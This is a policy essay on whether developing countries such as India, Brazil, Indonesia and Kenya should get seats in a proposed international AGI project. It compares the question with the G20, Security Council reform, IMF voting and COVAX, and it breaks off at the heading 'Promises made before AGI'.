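For its first 24 years, the G20 had one African member, South Africa. Nigeria asked to join in 2010 but did not get in. The African Union, which has 55 member states, sought full membership for seven years before getting it, according to JURIST's *G20 announces African Union as new permanent member at India summit* (2023).

Macky Sall, then president of Senegal and chair of the African Union (AU), raised the AU's absence from the G20 at the group's Bali summit in 2022. India's foreign minister later recalled that Narendra Modi had promised Sall there that he would get the AU in (Asianet Newsable's *'PM Modi's guarantee'*). Modi proposed the AU's membership to the other leaders in June 2023, with Chinese support, and they agreed at the New Delhi summit that September. The African (2023) considered the AU's admission a win for Modi's efforts to portray India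 as a voice for the Global South.

The African Union's admission to the G20 is probably the best example for advocates of wider membership. India had attended the group's leaders' summits since 2008, and it used its turn as host in 2023 to bring the African Union in. But that came fifteen years after the first summit, and an AGI project might settle its most important questions in much less time.

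After the African Union (AU) joined the G20, governments without their own seat, such as Kenya's, could at least try to influence what the AU's representatives said there. DW's *AU to join G20 as India boosts Global South* (2023) notes that the AU had suspended six members ruled by juntas, so those governments could not do even that. A regional seat therefore also leaves some people out, although their neighbours make that decision rather than Washington.

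The next gains for Africa came mainly from South Africa's turn as host in 2025. G20 finance ministers endorsed a framework for Africa that covered debt, reform of the development banks, the cost of capital and cross-border infrastructure. *Empowering Africa's Voice Within the G20* (Kachingwe, 2026) reports on two conferences, held between October 2025 and March 2026, at which Africans discussed how to turn their presence at the G20 into lasting influence. The need for these conferences suggests that the seat had not yet given them much.

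### Miami, 2026

The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and then took over the group's presidency. President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa in 2026. He repeated claims about the treatment of white Afrikaners that South Africa's government rejects, and accused it of not handing over the presidency properly. By April, American officials had refused to accredit South Africa's finance minister for a G20 meeting.

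Anil Sooklal, a South African envoy, protested that no single country could change the G20's composition, and ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026) notes that several other members disagreed with Washington. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, urged the United States to invite South Africa. The American list for Miami still leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, which is not a G20 member (The Rio Times, *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites*, 2026). According to BAKS, Germany's federal academy for security policy, the G20 has no treaty, legal identity or secretariat of its own. South Africa therefore had no rule or court to appeal to.

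This left the AU as the only African member taking part. The Citizen's *AU chief slams US over SA ban* quotes AU Commission head Mahmoud Ali Youssouf condemning the exclusion and saying that the AU had "relied on" South Africa to voice the continent's expectations. SABC News described a growing debate over whether the AU should boycott Miami in solidarity. Burundi, which chairs the AU this year, nonetheless expects its president to attend.

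The American G20 presidency dropped most of South Africa's agenda in favour of deregulation, energy supply and "super intelligence". In *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?*, the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, found "little pushback" from the AU. When finance ministers issued a statement in September, China withheld its support from four paragraphs, while the AU backed the whole text.

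A defender of the AU could cite the $2.9 billion in cash and goods that donors promised that month at an Ebola meeting Washington convened under the G20's name, though donors might well have done the same without an AU seat. A defender could also argue that a boycott would have left no African member present. South Africa's finance minister similarly assured Africans that they would still have a global audience through the AU (Africa in Fact).

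Having both kinds of seat is an advantage, because the United States could shut out one African country without shutting out Africa. But it could also set the agenda for the African member that remained, much as sceptics would have predicted.

### Uniting for Consensus

The G20 also created losers within regions by admitting Indonesia but not Malaysia, and South Africa but not Nigeria. Even Japan, which was included, felt that it was losing its position as Asia's representative because China, India, Indonesia and South Korea were included too. These disputes stayed fairly quiet, perhaps because G20 membership confers no legal power and a country left out one year can hope for an invitation the next. The fight over Security Council seats has been much worse.

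The UN Security Council has fifteen members. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are permanent members and can veto its decisions, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaign together for permanent seats as the Group of Four (G4). Their opponents began to organise in the 1990s as the "Coffee Club" and now call themselves Uniting for Consensus. Italy leads the group, which also includes Pakistan, Argentina, Mexico, South Korea, Canada, Spain and Turkey.

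Most of these countries have an obvious rival. Pakistan has fought several wars with India and doesn't want it to have a permanent say over disputes such as Kashmir. Argentina and Mexico do not accept that Brazil speaks for Latin America, and Italy feels much the same about Germany, as South Korea does about Japan. They also argue on principle that a state facing regular elections has to answer to the others, while a permanent member never does.

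In July 2005 these countries, the G4 and the African Union each put a plan to the General Assembly:

| | G4 plan | African Union plan | Uniting for Consensus plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the Council | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| New permanent seats | 6 | 6 | None |
| Veto for new permanent members | Not unless a review 15 years later granted it | Yes, from the start | Does not arise |
| New elected seats | 4 | 5 | 10 |
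| Immediate re-election | No | No | Yes, if the regional group allows it |

The African plan followed the Ezulwini Consensus, the common position that African governments had adopted that March. They demanded at least two permanent African seats and five elected ones. They said they opposed the veto in principle, but that as long as it existed, every permanent member should have it. The AU would choose which countries filled the seats, which put off the contest between Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt and let all three support the same text.

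The G4 needed two thirds of the General Assembly, or 128 of its 191 members at the time, and could not reach that number without Africa's 53 votes. Its foreign ministers met AU negotiators in London in late July to discuss a compromise in which the African states would have dropped their demand for an immediate veto. An AU summit in Addis Ababa rejected the compromise on 4 August. None of the three plans came to a vote.

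Uniting for Consensus was one of several reasons the G4's plan failed. China campaigned hard against a seat for Japan, the United States supported Japan but opposed the G4's plan, and the Charter requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment. Uniting for Consensus made a two-thirds majority much harder to reach and gave undecided governments another plan to support. More than twenty years later, the Council still has five permanent members, and African governments still demand the veto.

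### Which prediction did best?

The case for a small founding group is stronger on this question, because seats for a few satisfied mainly the states that got them. After 2008, Brazil and China became defenders of the G20, while Norway, Nigeria and the 3G's members kept asking for ways to be heard. At the Security Council, Pakistan, Argentina and Mexico organised to oppose seats for India and Brazil.

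The sceptics' prediction held up well in 2026. But they are too pessimistic about the G20 as a whole, since emerging economies did gain IMF votes and places on the Financial Stability Board. The newcomers in 2008 had money that the rich countries needed, whereas the AU in 2026 had very little that Washington needed.

Advocates of wider membership can still claim that including some developing countries is better than including none. Støre denounced the G20 but thought it might be more representative than the G8, and India helped bring in the AU. This evidence supports a modest gain in acceptance, and only if the first members use their position to bring in others. It also comes almost entirely from governments and diplomats. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary people in Senegal thought better of the G20 because India or South Africa belonged to it.

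### Who would object to India, Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya?

Nobody has offered any of the four a seat in an AGI project, so the best guide is who has objected to them before.

Pakistan's objection to a seat for India would be the most dangerous. An AGI project could eventually design weapons or break codes, so Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, would have much more to fear from an Indian seat in the project than from one on the Security Council. It would probably ask China for something comparable. It could also have more reason to steal the model or threaten war, which Forethought hoped to prevent by sharing benefits.

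Argentina and Mexico would probably object to Brazil again, but mostly over status. Argentina could add that it belongs to Pax Silica and Brazil does not. Malaysia might make a similar complaint about Indonesia, especially since Malaysian factories package and test a large share of the world's chips. But Indonesia is by far the largest country in ASEAN and has no enemy there comparable to what Pakistan is to India.

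Kenya would find it hard to explain why the founders chose it. Nigeria has about four times as many people, and South Africa and Egypt have much larger economies. Even tiny Djibouti has competed with Kenya for an elected seat on the UN Security Council. The AU endorsed Kenya in 2019, by 37 votes to 13, but Djibouti ran anyway, arguing that Kenya had already had more turns. Djibouti took 78 votes in the first round in the General Assembly, and Kenya won only in the second round.

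### Regional seats, rotation and election

The founders could avoid choosing between Kenya and Nigeria by giving the seat to the African Union. Belgium once proposed a similar approach for the whole G20, with countries grouped into constituencies as they are at the IMF. Intelsat also did something similar by pooling quotas.

A regional seat works well for broad questions, such as which values to train into the AI, because 55 governments can debate those in public and instruct their representative. It is poorly suited to secret or urgent questions. The African Union (AU) could not consult 55 capitals about a weakness in an unreleased model without the news getting out, so the founders and African governments would all have to trust one cleared official to decide. On Forethought's terms, the seat would also cost many times the AU's annual budget.

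Regional seats also depend on a working regional body. South Asia's regional body has not held a summit since 2014, largely because of the quarrel between India and Pakistan, so regional seats fail in the region with the worst rivalry.

Rotating the seat would give Nigeria a turn after Kenya. Rotation does little harm in a forum like the G20, but a state leaving the AGI board would keep what it had learned, so after five two-year terms, five governments would know the project's secrets instead of one. The turns would also be unequal. If the board chose the first AGI's values in the second year, the country that joined in the third would have missed the most important decision.

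Election by the region looks more promising to me than either, and the Security Council has long experience of it. In 1963 the General Assembly approved four more elected seats on the Council, although France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. No proposal for new permanent seats has got that far. Uniting for Consensus, which includes Argentina, objects to permanence more than to enlargement, so Argentina might tolerate a Brazilian representative who had to win its vote every few years.

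Regions can fail to agree, as Latin America did in 2006, when Guatemala and Venezuela competed through dozens of ballots for one Security Council seat before both withdrew in favor of Panama. A harder problem is that the founders would not control who won. If African governments elected South Africa, the present American administration would very likely refuse to share secrets with it. The treaty could partly address this by setting security conditions before any election and requiring a large majority of members to exclude a winner, so that no government could do so alone.

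Elections would not reassure Pakistan, since India would be very unlikely to let its neighbours vote on its seat. If the founders wanted India as a member, they would have to address Pakistan's fears directly, perhaps by barring every member from using the project's models against another country and letting inspectors Pakistan trusted check compliance.

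## How many votes make a seat count

Suppose African governments elect Kenya to the board and the founders agree to share the project's papers with it. The Kenyan minister's seat is still a token one unless her vote could change a decision. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have the longest record on this question, because their members have argued for twenty years about how many votes developing countries should have.

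### Quotas and the 85 percent rule

The IMF lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills, and almost every country belongs to it. *IMF Reforms* (Nelson and Weiss 2014), a report for the US Congress, explains that each member has a quota based on its weight in the world economy. The quota sets how much money the member must commit, influences how much it can borrow, and determines most of its votes. Each member also gets the same number of "basic votes", which together make up 5.502 percent of all votes, according to the IMF.

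The majority needed at the IMF depends on the decision. Approving a loan takes a majority of the votes cast, and changing the interest rate on loans takes 70 percent of all votes. Raising quotas or amending the founding treaty takes 85 percent, so any group with more than 15 percent can stop it. The share of votes needed to stop a decision under a given rule is called the blocking share. In 2014 the United States had 16.75 percent, and no other member could block alone. The United States has taken care to keep this power. As its share fell towards 20 percent in the 1970s, members raised the threshold from 80 percent to 85.

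A small share can still matter if it gives a group enough votes to block a decision. Under the voting shares that IMF members agreed in 2010, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa hold 14.1 percent of the votes, too few to block a decision that requires 85 percent. With Indonesia they hold 15.1 percent, which is enough. Indonesia's share is less than 1 percent, and it would not change whether a group with 10 or 16 percent could block a decision.

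### The IMF reforms of 2008 and 2010

Before 2006, Belgium had more votes at the IMF than India, and China had the same number as Canada. Members agreed to a small correction in 2006 and larger ones in 2008 and 2010. The percentages below come from the IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010).

| | Before 2006 | After the 2008 reform | After the 2010 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
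| United States | 17.0 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| China | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| India | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Brazil | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Kenya | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All emerging and developing countries | 39.4 | 42.1 | 44.7 |

*Share of total votes, in percent. The 2008 reform took effect in 2011 and the 2010 reform in 2016.*

China's share doubled, and India and Brazil entered the ten largest members by quota. Indonesia and Kenya finished almost exactly where they had started.

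The IMF (2011) described the 2010 package as moving over 6 percent of quotas to "dynamic" emerging and developing economies. That figure was accurate, but a good part of the shift came from other developing countries, including Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Nigeria and South Africa. Developing countries as a whole gained 2.8 percentage points of quota share and 2.6 points of vote share. China alone gained 2.3 points of vote share, and South Korea and Singapore, which the IMF counted as developing, gained 0.6 between them. Without these three, the developing world's share of votes fell slightly.

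The IMF could fairly reply that it protected the poorest members, and that 102 emerging and developing countries kept or increased their quota shares. But the earlier reforms had followed a similar pattern. Common Dreams (2009) calculated that Brazil, Russia, India, China and Mexico had gained one percentage point of the votes, of which 0.4 points came from high-income countries and the rest from 163 other countries. Larger shares for Brazil or India therefore came partly at the expense of countries like Nigeria.

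### Waiting for Congress

IMF members approved the second package in December 2010, but it could not take effect without American consent, and US law requires Congress to authorise any change in the country's quota. The Obama administration had helped promote the reform. According to Nelson and Weiss, it would have left total American commitments to the IMF unchanged and the US veto intact. Opponents in Washington argued that the IMF had found money elsewhere and that emerging economies might not share its values. Congress approved the package only in December 2015, and it took effect the next month.

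Douglas Rediker, a former American official at the IMF, wrote in 2012 that Washington's aim on these reforms had been to "gain political good will" by leading the effort to fix an unfair structure. An allied AGI project would have a similar reason for admitting Brazil or Kenya. The United States then delayed the IMF reforms for five years and probably lost much of the good will.

In the next reform, in 2023, members agreed to raise every quota by 50 percent, which leaves everyone's share unchanged. Context.ph reports that many of them would also have supported a redistribution. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) attributes the deadlock to powerful members that do not want to lose influence. Japan, for example, still has slightly more votes than China.

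Even this increase has stalled. It needs the consent of members holding 85 percent of quotas, and by late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). The United States holds over 17 percent, so the increase cannot take effect without its consent. Bretton Woods Project (2026), a London group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reported in April that the United States had still not ratified it. In October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF had sufficient resources (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026)), which suggests that he did not consider the increase urgent.

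### A third African chair

In November 2024, Sub-Saharan Africa gained a third director on the IMF's executive board, which brought the board to 25. The board makes the IMF's day-to-day decisions. The largest members have their own directors, and the others share directors in groups. Before the change, two directors represented about 45 Sub-Saharan countries, so each had to speak for more than twenty governments.

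The new director brought no new votes, because three African directors now share the votes that two had. All of Africa has only about 5.6 percent of the total. But the board usually settles matters by discussion rather than by formal vote, so another well-briefed African director may change some loans, though she still could not stop anything the larger members wanted.

Members also promised to produce, by June 2025, a guide to redistributing quotas. Bretton Woods Project (2025) found that they had put this off to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. Under these Diriyah principles (IMF, 2026), quotas should better reflect the world economy, but without "excessive change" for any member in a single review. The principles also use the 2025 board as the baseline, which should help Africa keep its third chair. The G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries that coordinates on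 these matters, welcomed the principles as an "important milestone".

Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* reports that the same group had said the failure to redistribute votes in 2023 undermined the IMF's legitimacy. By Boston University's count, emerging and developing countries make up 60 percent of the world economy but hold 40 percent of the votes. The current review should end in 2028, so the next redistribution will come at least eighteen years after members agreed on the last one.

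### The World Bank's 4.59 points

In April 2010 the World Bank announced a similar change. Global Policy Forum's *World Bank Revamps Voting Structure* (2010) reports the official figure of a 4.59-percentage-point shift in voting power to developing and transition countries since 2008. That raised their share to just over 47 percent, which looked close to parity with the rich countries.

Jakob Vestergaard and Robert Wade disputed this in *Protecting Power* (2013), pointing out that the Bank's category of developing and transition countries included several high-income ones. When they counted only low- and middle-income countries, which are the Bank's borrowers, their share of the votes rose from about 35 to just over 38 percent, and high-income countries kept more than 60 percent.

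The founders of an AGI project could produce a similar headline by counting Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as members from the Global South.

### Two new banks

The dissatisfied countries founded banks of their own while remaining in the IMF and the World Bank. When the leaders of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa met in Fortaleza in July 2014, they complained about the stalled IMF reform and founded the New Development Bank. Each of the five took an equal share, and none has a veto. China also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016, ten days before the IMF reform took effect. India is its second-largest shareholder, and Britain, Germany and France joined despite American objections.

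China would probably have founded a bank even if Congress had voted promptly, since it had money to lend and construction companies looking for work. The delay mainly gave other governments a good reason to join. The Asian bank also has weighted voting. China has about a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three quarters, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

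A government unhappy with its share of an AGI project would find it harder to start a rival than one unhappy with its share of a development bank. The five countries that founded the New Development Bank had large enough reserves to do so, but only China among them could now come close to building a rival AGI.

### The Banzhaf index

A member's share of votes can be a poor guide to its power. In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a better measure. It counts, for each member, the groups that have enough votes to pass a decision but would fall short if that member left. A member's Banzhaf index is its count divided by the total of all members' counts.

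If three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51 to pass, three groups can win: the first voter with the second, the first with the third, and all three together. The first voter is essential to all three groups, and each of the others to only one. The Banzhaf index is therefore 60 percent for the first voter and 20 percent for each of the others, so the voter with 1 vote has as much power as the voter with 49.

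Under the shares that Forethought proposed for an AGI project, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Its voting power index would be 100 percent and every other member's would be zero. India's would stay at zero even if it bought all 23 percent of the equity that is for sale. The simple-majority decisions would include the timing of training runs, which the draft treaty doesn't list as a major decision, although a general policy on scaling models up would need two thirds of the votes.

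### Two thirds of what?

Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI, would need two thirds of the votes. If all shareholders vote, the United States is 14.7 points short. The eight other founders have 15 points between them. Forethought does not say how they would divide these, but an equal split would give each 1.875. The United States would then need all eight, or seven of them and another 1.5 points from outside the founding group.

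The nine founders together hold 67 percent of the votes, which leaves at most 33 percent for everyone else. Blocking a major decision takes more than 33.3 percent. If the founders agreed, they could pass any decision even if every other government joined and voted against it.

Outside votes would matter if a founder dissented. The table shows what the four countries would receive from the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing, if 180 countries with 7.5 billion people qualified.

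| | Equal half | Population half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Indonesia | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Kenya | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

*Percent of the project's equity.*

The four countries have about two billion people, but their combined 1.46 points are slightly less than the 1.54 that the United States would need if New Zealand refused.

None of the four countries would get a board seat this way either, because a seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya are far below that. India's reserved share is almost exactly 1 percent, but the founders would give it that equity, so India would have invested nothing.

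It is also uncertain whether reserved equity carries votes, because the draft treaty can be read either way. It lists influence only as a benefit of membership, yet it sets vote shares in proportion to equity and denies votes to companies but not to countries in good standing.

The answer matters less for Kenya's 0.07 percent than for the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold. If only equity with a vote counts, the founders would hold all of it at the start, and the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 78 percent, enough to take every major decision alone. If the reserved equity voted too, the American share would be 67.5 percent, still just enough. The two-thirds rule would then begin to constrain the United States only when other governments had bought a little over 1 point. If the reserved equity had no vote, they would have to buy more than 11 points. Shares that companies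 bought would not reduce the American share of the vote, so if companies bought more than half of what was for sale, the United States might keep its two thirds permanently.

### Five newcomers with money

Suppose India, Brazil, Indonesia and two other governments buy all 23 points, 4.6 each, and the reserved equity has no vote. This case should favour the Global South. There are 90 votes, and a major decision needs 60. The table gives the Banzhaf index under the 60-vote rule alone, and under Forethought's version, which also requires six of the nine founders to agree.

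| | Share of votes | Index, two-thirds rule only | Index, six founders must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.8% | 84.1% | 24.9% |
| Each of the other eight founders | 2.1% | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| Each of the five newcomers | 5.1% | 2.0% | 0% |

Under the two-thirds rule alone, each newcomer has some power, though less than its votes suggest, and the extra condition removes it entirely. The United States and any five other founders hold 61.4 votes, so once six founders agree, the decision has passed without any newcomer's vote. The condition does check the power of the United States. But if a point of equity cost 1 percent of a $1 trillion training run, each newcomer would have paid $46 billion for a vote that could not change any decision.

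These figures depend on the equal split among the eight. If Japan and Germany took most of the 15 points and New Zealand very little, some groups of six founders would fall short of 60 votes, and the newcomers would regain a little power. The index also unrealistically treats every grouping as equally likely. Australia will side with Washington more often than India will, so India's chance of casting the deciding vote is probably lower than the index implies. But the index doesn't measure the influence a member gets from arguing well or threatening to leave.

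### Which decisions could the seat change?

A seat is substantive if the member's vote could change the outcome of decisions that matter to it. This needs checking for each kind of decision, because a member's power can vary between them. At the IMF, India can help to block a quota increase if it finds enough partners, but its 2.6 percent of the vote will rarely decide whether another country gets a loan.

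Kenya has only 0.14 percent of the IMF's votes, but it counts as much as the United States toward one of the two requirements for amending the IMF's treaty. Three fifths of the members must agree to an amendment, and those members must hold 85 percent of the votes. In 2014 three fifths meant 113 of 188 countries, so any 76 countries could block an amendment, however small their quotas.

The founders of an AGI project could borrow this rule without giving up much. They could replace the requirement that six founders agree with one for two thirds of the votes plus a majority of either all member governments or the newcomers alone. They could limit this to a few decisions, such as the AI's values, amendments to the treaty and who is in good standing. With enough allies, India and Kenya could then block these decisions, but not force them through. Extending the rule to urgent decisions would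 be riskier, since someone might use it to block a pause.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* assumes that the United States would not agree to less influence than the plan gives it. The IMF gives some reason to doubt this. The United States has belonged to it for eighty years without ever holding a majority of the votes, and has insisted mainly on its veto. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 percent of the votes would be enough for a veto. The other 18 points of its 52 percent share would let the United States decide ordinary matters alone, and Washington would have to judge how much that mattered to it. The main weakness of the IMF comparison is that AGI may matter more to the United States than the IMF ever has.

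If the founders want the newcomers to have a blocking share, they would be wise to put it in the first treaty. The IMF's 2008 reform took three years to come into force and its 2010 reform took five, although neither threatened the American veto. In an AGI project, a promise to redistribute votes later could still need Congress's approval when the board chooses the values of the first AGI.

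## Seats compared with delivered benefits

If most newcomers would hold too few votes to change decisions, they might do better to ask for benefits instead of seats. A Kenyan with a cheap and competent AI doctor on her phone may not care who sits on the board. Whether a project could earn acceptance this way depends on how much people care about results compared with having a say, and on whether the founders would deliver the benefits.

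### What survey experiments found

In late 2016, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested the first of these questions on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read one favourable sentence about an international body, such as that it held its meetings in public, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. Each person did this for the UN's work on military conflicts, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

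| What people read about | Kind of quality | Gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy at home | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decisions | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

The three sentences about results raised confidence by 0.43 points on average, and the three about procedure raised it by nearly as much, 0.38. Dellmuth and colleagues concluded that it would be a mistake to reduce legitimacy to either results or procedure. But equal say, the quality closest to a seat, had the smallest effect of the six. It had no statistically significant effect on confidence in any of the three bodies taken separately, although the smaller samples made effects harder to detect. Equal distribution of benefits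 did raise confidence in the IMF.

The IMF is probably the best guide of the three to an AGI project, because it has real power over national economies. Five of the six qualities mattered for the IMF, compared with two for the UN's work on conflicts and none for its work on climate. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people expect more from institutions with more authority. If so, people would judge an AGI project on nearly all of these qualities.

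The public seems to care less about giving up a veto than one might expect. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, described a "Global Climate Conference" to 1,600 Germans and 1,600 Americans. The descriptions varied in whether a decision needed every country's agreement or only a majority's, and in whether the national legislature had to approve the result. People understood that they were losing national control, at least when the legislature's approval wasn't required, but they did not rate the conference as significantly more or less legitimate.

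This does not prove that voting rules make no difference. For the most extreme change, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −13 to +5 percentage points in the United States and from −3 to +15 in Germany, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. People who thought the conference had good procedures and good results also tended to think it legitimate, but that is a correlation. In other experiments, on cross-border air pollution, Germans and Britons cared about both procedure and results, and were less tolerant of poor results when the procedure was also poor. People might therefore be unforgiving after an accident at a project that had excluded other countries.

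These experiments leave out most of the people whose acceptance is at issue. Filipinos and South Africans were the only respondents from developing countries, and no respondent lived in a low-income country. Both groups answered online and in English, when only about half of South Africans and just over 40 percent of Filipinos used the internet. None of the experiments tested whether people would think better of a body because their own country, or a neighbour, had a seat on it.

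Governments also differ from their publics in what they know about the project. A Kenyan voter may never learn how the board divides its votes, but the Kenyan minister who decides whether to sign will know exactly. Her colleagues at the United Nations have asked for both a say in decisions and material benefits.

### Whom people trust with AI

Polling gives some support to the idea that people can accept an authority in which they have no vote. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent did and 34 percent did not. Majorities in Nigeria, Indonesia and Kenya trusted the EU, though none of these countries has a say in its decisions. In Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, a third or fewer did.

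An American-led project would start from a worse position. In the same survey, the median was 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, which cites Stanford's AI Index. American leadership may also reduce legitimacy by itself. In a survey experiment in Brazil and France, Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs*, found that Chinese leadership of an international organisation lowered its legitimacy and, to their surprise, that American leadership did too.

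Being good at AI does not seem to be enough to earn trust. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States, yet China was not the country people trusted most. If the project's founders hope to win people over with results, those results would need to reach them, because a capable model in another country's data centre may only frighten them.

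There is some public support for sharing control of AI, even in the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens generally preferred international to national governance of AI, and public governance to self-regulation by companies. Americans surveyed for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* favoured multinational and public-private partnerships when choosing which of six kinds of institution they would trust to manage advanced AI, even though they had rated American dominance in AI as very important. But people who favour multinational partnerships may not have considered whether a country such as Brazil should help decide when a model is safe. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most and the rival government least.

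### What the founders could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) groups the options into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money. It helps to treat skills and technology as a separate category, because founders can't take them back after sharing them.

| Benefit | Example | Main risk | Could the founders withdraw it? |
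|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Cheap use of the project's AI over the internet | Someone uses it for cyberattacks or weapons research | Yes, within minutes |
| Computing power | A data centre in Nairobi | The operator trains forbidden models or lets a rival use the chips | Partly, by refusing repairs and new chips |
| Money | A share of profits or equity | Officials steal it, or it keeps a repressive government in office | Yes, by stopping payment |
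| Skills | Training for engineers and regulators | The best graduates emigrate | No |
| Technology | Chip designs, training methods or model weights | Secrets spread, and nobody can recall them | No |

The founders would rather give access, which they can monitor and cut off, while a recipient that fears losing access in a quarrel would rather have the technology itself. Teaching skills is the best compromise, since an engineer who can run a hospital's AI system is little help to anyone who wants to steal the weights. However, Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top AI talent moves abroad, so a training scheme in Nairobi might end up supplying companies in California.

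Access to the model is worth much less without an internet connection. Okolo and Raji put internet use at 27 percent in low-income countries. Offline farmers could still gain if a clinic or an agricultural office used the model for them, but someone would have to fund the clinic or office.

### Ownership without a seat

A country could also own part of AGI without joining an intergovernmental project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. He describes this as basically the status quo with improvements, and offers it as an option to compare with others, without much confidence that it is the best.

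Shareholders would not necessarily have much influence. Bostrom suggests classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, while the others might go only to citizens of countries that agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote class reserved for founders. If the company issued a million shares, of which 1,000 had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of those 1,000 shares would outvote everyone else while owning 0.1 percent of the company. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations, and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread.

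He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence through global share ownership, but argues that the realistic alternative, an American government project, would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans about 0.96.

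The same method favors his proposal less when the alternative is an allied project. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 9 percent of the world's people. If all those people held equal stakes, the coefficient would be about 0.91, the same as for global share ownership. Adding India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya on equal terms, which nobody is offering, would lower it to about 0.66.

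Bostrom's model has one advantage for a country like Brazil, which could invest without asking the founders to trust it with secrets. Kenya could too, in principle, but it couldn't then spend that money on schools or debt payments. Charities or development banks could buy shares on behalf of the poor, as Bostrom suggests, but those buyers would hold the votes.

### Two billion doses

COVAX is the best recent test of a promise to share a new technology with countries that did not control it. The World Health Organization, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research fund CEPI set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. Richer participants would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. The plan was to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, about 1.3 billion of them to the poorer group. The billionth dose arrived in Rwanda on 15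 January 2022, so COVAX delivered less than half of its 2021 target on time.

Rich governments signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had the money to do so, and took most of the early supply. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government held back exports, and the institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. Donated doses filled part of the gap but often arrived close to expiry. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason.

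India's part in this counts against the expectation that a large developing country will look after the others. During a terrible epidemic, its government put its own citizens first, as the American government had done. An Indian member of an AGI board might likewise protect Kenya's interests only when they didn't conflict with India's.

Voting rights did not help much either. Developing countries' governments hold five of the 28 seats on Gavi's board, but the board had no power to release vaccine doses from factories in Pune or Michigan.

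African governments responded by trying to depend less on promises from others. The African Union ordered 220 million doses directly from Johnson & Johnson, and in April 2021 it set a target for Africa to make 60 percent of the vaccines it uses by 2040. Its vaccine envoy, Strive Masiyiwa, complained publicly that COVAX had not been open about its shortage of money and supply. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, spoke of "vaccine apartheid". The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 gave developing countries a target set in advance. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Governments left the detailed rules to a later annex.

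COVAX was not a failure overall, because it delivered nearly two billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023. Governments that had denounced it kept accepting doses. People tend to take useful goods from institutions they distrust, so the founders of an AGI project could not treat demand for their models as a sign of legitimacy.

### Promises made before AGI

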